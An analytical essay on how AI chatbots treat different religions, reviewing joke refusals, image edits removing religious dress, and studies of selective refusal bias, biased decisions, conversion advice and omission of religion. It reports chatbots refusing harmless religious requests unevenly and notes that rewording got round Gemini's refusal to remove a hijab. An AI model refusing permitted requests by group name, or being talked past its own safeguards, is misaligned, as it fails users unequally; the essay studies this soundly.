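Religion Dispatches blames both the training data and OpenAI's "content filters". The refusals don't seem to come from a filter. An app usually shows a stock message when a filter blocks something, but ChatGPT's refusals differed in wording from episode to episode and referred to the particular request, and two included offers of other jokes. A plain request for a joke about Muhammad also contains nothing hateful for a filter to catch, though classifiers sometimes flag text because it names a group.

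These were most likely trained refusals. The wording can't prove it, because a company can make a block look like a refusal, as ByteDance did with Doubao. OpenAI could also have mentioned religion in a system prompt. ChatGPT's claim that it had to follow guidelines doesn't show that OpenAI did this, because a model can learn such phrases in training.

The reasons given in the refusals are poor evidence of the cause. GPT-4 refused some requests on the grounds that it couldn't joke about religious groups, but it joked about Jews. Its training had apparently led it to cite a general rule when refusing some requests, but not to apply that rule to similar cases. This could happen if the people who wrote and rated its training examples had often marked down jokes about Muhammad and seldom seen one about Krishna. Jagannathan, who hadn't seen the training data, suspects a similar cause, since American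 developers would know more about what matters to Christians and Muslims. Golan, who hadn't seen the data either, told Ynetnews that the training texts probably portray Muslims more often as a minority to treat with care.

Researchers could at least examine the model underlying Meta AI. *Divine LLaMAs* (2024) found that one version of Llama 3 refused more often when asked about Jews and Muslims than about most other groups, though the test concerned emotions rather than jokes. Training can therefore produce uneven refusals, but this finding doesn't show that training caused the unequal treatment of Ram and Muhammad.

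Of these complaints, the Thoth episode is the most likely to involve a separate filter. ChatGPT offered to reword the request into something the system might accept, made several attempts and gave up. A chatbot would behave like that if a filter kept rejecting its requests without explaining why. It would have had to guess at the reasons, which could explain why it mentioned worshippers of the ibis. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have refused the Thoth request without a filter, then kept refusing because it had already done so. Asking for a wolf in a new conversation would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

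With the hijab, the cause seems to be a missing rule. A filter that checks only the finished picture would have no reason to block a clothed woman with uncovered hair, because the harm shows only when the picture is compared with the original. Gemini's first refusal must therefore have depended on the request, which is why new wording got round it. SmarterArticles argues that companies borrowed their image rules from laws and policies on intimate pictures shared without consent, so the rules restrict exposed skin but not the removal of religious dress. ChatGPT's results fit this explanation well, since it removed three kinds of religious clothing but refused to remove a dress.

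### Should every religion get the same answer?

ChatGPT treated the hijab, the turban and the habit identically, but critics objected that it ignored what the clothing means to the people who wear it. In the joke episodes, people had objected to unequal treatment. A company can't satisfy both complaints by giving every religion the same answer.

Supporters of identical treatment can cite Jagannathan's complaint that ChatGPT joked about a religion that doesn't believe in blasphemy but not about those that do. A chatbot that adjusts to each religion's taboos gives the most protection to the believers who object most strongly, and makes more jokes about the religions of those who tolerate them. It also has to decide whose beliefs count. The scholar thought that OpenAI had in effect defined religion by which gods it protected, and that if jokes about Jesus are unacceptable, so are jokes about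 the Buddha.

Minority status is no easier to apply, because it differs between countries. Hindus are a large majority in India but about 1% of Americans, and people in both countries use the same ChatGPT. Applying the same rule to every religion avoids these judgements, and outsiders can check it by swapping the names in a prompt.

The usual reply is that the same act can mean different things in different religions. Churches commonly display pictures of Jesus, while many Muslims object to any picture of Muhammad, so a chatbot that draws both on request breaks a taboo only with the second. A joke about Krishna and butter repeats a story that Hindus tell affectionately, so replacing Krishna with a figure from another religion doesn't produce an equivalent joke.

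*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too much on treating groups alike and has ignored history and context that can justify treating them differently. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) adds that rigidly treating groups equally can lead to serious factual errors. For instance, a model that gave the same answers about every religion would get their dietary laws wrong.

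The risk of harm also differs. The ice-hockey joke is about the crucifixion and makes no claim about Christians, whereas a joke about stingy Jews repeats a stereotype that people have used to justify persecuting them. For images, Young cites a study by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate of 1,326 posts of AI-generated pictures in India. Sexualised pictures of Muslim women got the most engagement, at 6.7 million interactions. Eviane Leidig, the centre's research director, told *The Guardian* that removing a veil may break no platform rule but is "still harmful". On this view, a company that knows which edits people use for harassment should consider this.

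But somebody has to measure the taboos and the risks, and measuring them by the danger of a violent reaction rewards threats. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* itself warns that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination. Its first attempts to get models to recognise when groups should be treated differently were not promising. There is also no sign that ChatGPT was weighing harm in the joke episodes. It refused to tell a joke about a Hindu mystic but told one about a Hindu god, and GPT-4 told the jokes about Jews.

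Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, look for a position between the two. They asked five models for jokes told by a member of one group about another, then swapped the groups, and found that the models were stricter with jokes that "punch down" at a group with less power. They argue that extra leniency stereotypes some speakers as weak and extra suspicion punishes others for who they are, though many people would defend the difference. They want models to refuse malicious jokes about any group and to stop blocking harmless ones just because they mention a religion. They also want models to consider context, since the same words can mean different things depending on who says them to whom.

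I think this rule works well for jokes about believers. GPT-4 should have refused the joke about stingy Jews and could have told a harmless one about Muslims. If the rule is about consent, it also suggests an answer on head coverings. A chatbot would refuse to remove a real person's hijab, turban, habit or dress if that person would probably find it degrading. The rule is the same for everyone, but applying it requires knowing what each garment means to the wearer.

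A rule against malicious jokes works less well for sacred figures. People who agree with the rule can still disagree about whether a gentle joke about Muhammad is malicious, because some believers consider any joke about him an insult. A company has to choose between offending them and giving one religion a protection that the others don't get. It could at least say openly which it has chosen, so that a Hindu user who gets a joke about Krishna and a refusal for Muhammad knows whether the difference is deliberate.

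## Controlled tests of how models treat different religions

OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion every week. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) reports that from September 2025 to September 2026, about 45% of them were about Islam and 34% about Christianity, followed by Hinduism (4%), Judaism (2%) and Buddhism (1%). About 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts, 16 million about practices and holidays, and a similar number about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance.

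At this scale, a small difference in treatment affects many people, since even Buddhism's 1% is 700,000 requests a week. The count may also miss some faiths. Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* how OpenAI recognises requests about modern Paganism and witchcraft.

The users who complained about ChatGPT's jokes had mostly asked for only one or two about each religion. Researchers can send hundreds of requests that differ only in the religion named, which makes it much easier to tell a real difference from chance.

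### From violent completions to refusals

In 2021 Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" and let it continue. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 66% of the continuations involved violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) adds that GPT-3 matched Muslims with terrorists in 23% of analogy tests.

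That version of GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so the association probably came from what people had written about Muslims. Fine-tuning didn't fully remove it from later models. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models that no longer showed open bias still showed bias when the prompt contained common Muslim names.

By 2024, chatbots refused most requests to attack a religion, but they refused more reliably for some religions than for others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 hostile requests from an existing collection, leaving a blank for the target group. One request was for an essay on why the group shouldn't have important jobs in technology firms, and another was for a blog post calling it unworthy of good education and health care. They filled the blanks with 41 groups, ten of them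 religious, and sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

All three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Atheists and Christians also had among the lowest refusal rates in every model. The differences across religions were statistically significant in every model. With 800 requests per group, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about five percentage points between two religions. Writing "Jewish people" instead of "Jews" made no significant difference.

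Every request was hostile, so the models should have refused them all. They therefore gave Taoists, atheists and Christians too little protection, and the test provides no evidence that they gave Jews or Muslims too much. It also doesn't measure how often they refuse harmless questions about Judaism or Islam, such as those a pupil might ask for homework.

The models' refusals seem to have depended partly on which group was named, not only on how hostile the request was. When Khorramrouz and Levy combined a religion or nationality that the models seldom protected with a transgender identity, GPT-4o and Llama in many cases refused much more often. A model that will insult Taoists but not Taoist transgender women is applying different standards to the same insult. Hate speech classifiers make a similar mistake when they give a text a higher score because it names a particular group.

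The figures for full refusals are reliable. A program identified most of them by stock phrases, and the models classified the remaining answers themselves. Two people checked a sample of 500 and almost always agreed with the labels for full refusals. The labels were much less accurate at separating full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer, and the two people often disagreed with each other about that distinction.

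Khorramrouz and Levy used Gemini's adjustable filters to separate the effects of the filters from those of the model. They tested Gemini with the filters off and again with them set to block only text with a high probability of being harmful. The overall mix of refusals and compliance hardly changed. Gemini treated the religions differently even with the filters off, so the model's own training was enough to produce unequal refusals.

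The filters might still have made the inequality worse. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the responses differed across religions, was 317 with the filters off and 701 with them on. This is weak evidence, because the researchers ran each setting only once and the statistic also depends on the number of answers. They did not try the stricter settings. Google partly funded the work through an unrestricted gift.

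### Decisions about people

A model that refuses to insult Muslims could still treat a Muslim worse when deciding on a loan. Mohammad and Sheikh designed MIRAGE to look for this in models newer than GPT-3, such as Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They wrote 1,200 prompts, each in a Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular version. Some repeat the GPT-3 completion test, with or without an instruction to reason step by step. Others give the model a case file and ask it to moderate a post, assess a loan application, summarise a refugee's claim or rate a job applicant. The evidence in each file could justify either outcome, and only one phrase reveals the person's religion.

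Unlike the 2021 test, this design also varies the context and language of the prompts. The researchers added news articles about recent conflicts, older conflicts or neutral subjects to 200 of the prompts, because a chatbot that searches the web adds such articles to its prompt. They also translated 400 prompts into Modern Standard Arabic and three dialects.

One of MIRAGE's measures can show religious bias in a model that has none. It averages the size of the difference between the decisions in each pair of cases, regardless of which side the difference favours. Suppose a model with no religious preference approves half of all loans at random. Its decisions on a Muslim and an otherwise identical Christian application will differ half the time, so this measure gives a bias of 50 percentage points. If the differences keep their plus or minus signs, they cancel out and the average is about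 zero. Mohammad and Sheikh plan to report both versions.

MIRAGE has not yet produced usable results. The draft's summary presents percentages as findings, but Mohammad and Sheikh later say the numbers are placeholders.

### Advice on changing religion

Israelsen and colleagues tested a kind of request that models would rarely refuse. A simulated user says that they have belonged to one religion all their life and are "now feeling drawn toward" another, and asks for the model's thoughts. The researchers used 14 religious positions, including atheism and agnosticism, which gave 14 × 13 = 182 possible conversions. They tested every conversion on 20 models from eight families, without a system prompt or any information about the user, and collected 3,640 answers.

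The LLM judge, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. To check the scores, six people independently rated 28 of the answers. They agreed closely with one another, and the judge's score was within one point of their consensus in 88% of comparisons.

This check is reassuring but small. The raters belonged to the research group and knew the group was looking for bias. They disagreed with the judge by about 0.8 points on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often presents two faiths as compatible. Some readers will take that as encouragement to convert and others as a reason to stay in their faith.

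For each religion, let J be the average score of the answers about joining it and L the average score of those about leaving it. The two main measures for a model are:

asymmetry = average over all religions of |J − L|

supportiveness = average over all religions of (J + L − 8)

If joining a religion scores 5.5 and leaving it scores 3.0, that religion's asymmetry is |5.5 − 3.0| = 2.5 and its supportiveness is 5.5 + 3.0 − 8 = 0.5, where 8 is twice the neutral score of 4. Here the model encourages people to join and mildly discourages them from leaving. If joining and leaving both scored 5.5, the asymmetry would be zero and the supportiveness 3, because the model would encourage people equally whether they were considering joining or leaving.

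Israelsen and colleagues don't object to a model encouraging or discouraging conversions, as long as it does so consistently. They also decline to describe asymmetry as bias. Religions differ in how open they are to new members, how much they demand and whether they allow people to hold other beliefs. Some don't accept converts, and a model that warns a user about this is only describing the religion accurately.

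The asymmetry measure ignores direction, as MIRAGE's measure of decisions does, so random variation alone will push it above zero. The finding that all 20 models were asymmetric is therefore less informative than it sounds. The patterns recurred when the researchers repeated the test, which is better evidence. In a smaller test with three models and four religious positions, the patterns also recurred under different wordings, such as "I have decided" instead of "I am feeling drawn".

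Second, the differences between J and L must add up to zero across the 14 religions, because every conversion means joining one religion and leaving another. Suppose a model gives a neutral 4 to every conversion except those to the Jehovah's Witnesses, which it gives a 2. Joining any other religion scores 4, but leaving one scores only about 3.85 on average, because one of the 13 destinations is the Jehovah's Witnesses. The other 13 religions therefore all look slightly favoured, although the model has not encouraged anyone to join them.

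### Which religions the models favoured

| Religion | Average advice across the 20 models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | Encourages joining, about neutral on leaving | All 20 favoured it |
| Bahá'í Faith, Sikhism | More support for joining than for leaving | Not unanimous |
| Sunni and Shia Islam, Hinduism, Judaism | Roughly equal for joining and leaving | Not unanimous |
| Buddhism | Roughly equal for joining and leaving | Sharply divided |
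| Atheism, agnosticism | Supports both, but leaving more | Not unanimous; Grok 4.20 strongly favoured both |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | Discourages joining, encourages leaving | All 20 disfavoured it |

The averages hide large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it. For nine of the 14 religions, the models disagreed too much for the researchers to report a common preference. The user's choice of chatbot therefore matters for most religions, but Catholics and Jehovah's Witnesses could each expect all 20 models to tilt the same way.

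On average, the Claude models discouraged conversions and the other model families encouraged them. Grok 4.20's treatment of the religions was by far the most uneven. It told one user that the change was "brave" and advised another not to rush. For every religion, more than a fifth of its answers strongly encouraged or discouraged the change. Of the six models the researchers studied most closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the religions most alike. Even so, it told a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that the organisation had a "well-documented history of failed prophecies".

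That answer may be good advice. When a Protestant user asked about the same move, GPT-5.4 mentioned the practice of shunning former members and suggested reading both the organisation's own materials and its critics. The judge scored this answer 2. Someone about to join would want to know about shunning, and leaving it out to keep the scores symmetrical would serve them badly. Researchers looking for unfairness would have to check whether the models give equally prominent warnings about other religions with similar drawbacks.

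Five of the paper's six authors work at Brigham Young University, which the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints owns. The sixth is at the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped fund the study. The Latter-day Saints are one of the 14 religions tested, so the researchers had an interest in how models treat minority churches. Others can check the work using the published prompts, formulas and example answers. The paper concludes that it is "abundantly clear that current model behaviors are unsatisfactory", which is stronger than its own caveats allow, since some of the asymmetry may be justified.

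### Protection from insults and advice against joining

A model could refuse to write insults about Jehovah's Witnesses and still advise a user not to become one. Safety training teaches models to refuse requests to attack people. A question about joining calls for an opinion about the organisation, which a model can give politely using what it has learned from news reports and former members' accounts. A company that trained the model only on requests for insults might never notice a bias in its advice about joining.

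A content filter wouldn't notice it either, since such advice is not hateful and the filter doesn't compare answers.

No study has yet tested the same model on both insults and advice about religions. Khorramrouz and Levy did not include Jehovah's Witnesses. They found that Jews and Muslims were the best protected from insults, but the models Israelsen and colleagues tested gave nearly symmetrical advice about both groups on average. Atheists did poorly on both tests, while Christians got little protection from insults even though Catholicism was the religion the models most favoured joining. These comparisons are only suggestive because the tests used different models from different years, but they indicate that a high refusal rate for insults is a poor guide to how a model will advise people about a religion.

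### Leaving religion out

A chatbot can also treat religions alike by ignoring all of them. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 questions that don't mention religion but that a religious person might answer with it in mind, such as how to forgive someone or save a marriage. An LLM judge found a mention of a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer or meditation in about 8% of the answers.

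For comparison, the researchers asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect an answer to mention religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives these results:

| Subject | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

Wingate told Axios that models send people with problems to family, friends or a therapist, but not to the clergy.

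The gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 343 and kept the 150 on which the models fell furthest short of people's expectations. Earlier, they had used a language model to select questions from real chats and told it to keep those where a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. The percentages therefore describe the questions with the largest gap and would be a misleading estimate for everyday advice.

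The survey asked people to imagine the question coming up between "two ordinary people", who may know each other's beliefs. It didn't ask what they wanted from a chatbot. The average rating was about 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "maybe". More religious people expected religion more often, but nonreligious people also gave it moderate ratings.

A more convincing result comes from the full set of 343 questions, where the correlation between people's expectations and the models' mentions of religion was only 0.26. The models were therefore not much more likely to bring up religion where people thought it relevant.

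The finding about practical questions is less certain. According to the paper's summary, models mention religion more readily when answering abstract questions, such as what happens after death, than when answering questions about personal situations such as grief. But the paper's results section lists grief among the subjects where models mentioned religion more. In the figures Axios reports, grief has the highest rate of the three subjects, and the gaps between people and models are all between 40 and 45 percentage points.

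Some of the omissions are also debatable. One of the 150 questions is "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered that it is about 13.8 billion years old, and the researchers object that it left out creation narratives. A chatbot that follows the evidence should give exactly that answer, even if many people associate the question with religion. In another example, GPT-5.4 suggested that a user who regretted past mistakes might talk to a "spiritual advisor", among others. The judge scored the answer as containing no religion, although the rules gave full credit for mentioning a religious leader.

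The researchers don't want religion in every answer. They suggest that a chatbot could mention religious support as one option or ask whether the user would like it. This seems sensible for grief or guilt, where an extra sentence is a small burden. But it would also bring back unequal treatment, because a chatbot that recommends prayer or a priest has to guess the user's religion. It could avoid guessing by suggesting "a leader in your faith, if you have one."

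The sociologist of religion Christopher Helland doubts that neutrality is possible. He told Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, that people have begun to treat chatbots as spiritual guides, and that chatbots gain more influence as users come to trust them. Brown also interviewed Raza Merchant, who built a chatbot for Shia Muslims because general-purpose ones often lacked the context to answer them accurately. As with the Gita chatbots, someone has to decide which scholars and texts represent the faith. Merchant's chatbot is supposed to tell users when Shia scholars disagree.

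### Tracing the cause

Changing only the name of the religion shows that the name affected the answer, but not whether the model learned the difference in pretraining or later. Khorramrouz and Levy switched off Gemini's adjustable filters, so they could rule out the filters as a necessary cause, but they did not look for the cause inside the models.

Israelsen and colleagues found that the religions involved accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, the choice of model for 15%, and differences in how models treated particular religions for a further 21%. They think such large differences between models are unlikely to come from pretraining data alone, and argue that training after pretraining plays a crucial role.

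I find this argument plausible but incomplete. The 15% mostly reflects how encouraging a model is in general, regardless of religion. As for the 21%, companies also choose and filter their pretraining data differently, so models could disagree about Buddhism before any fine-tuning. The unanimous results for Catholicism and the Jehovah's Witnesses are instead evidence of something that all the companies share, such as text from the web or similar ideas about what good advice looks like.

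Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the companies' published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and concluded that the companies probably hadn't planned for their models to leave religion out. The omission could be a side effect of training that rewards therapeutic or procedural advice. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more than the other models, and the researchers wonder whether posts from X in its training data are responsible. They didn't test either explanation.

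A better test would compare the pretrained version of an open-weight model with the version fully trained for chat, as Bladon and Bent did for countries. Pretrained models are bad at answering requests for advice, but they could complete a letter to a friend who is thinking of changing religion. Olmo 3 would be a good choice because its training data is public. If the pretrained version discouraged people from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, researchers could search its training documents for the source. If only the chat version did, they could look through the much smaller set of fine-tuning examples and ratings.
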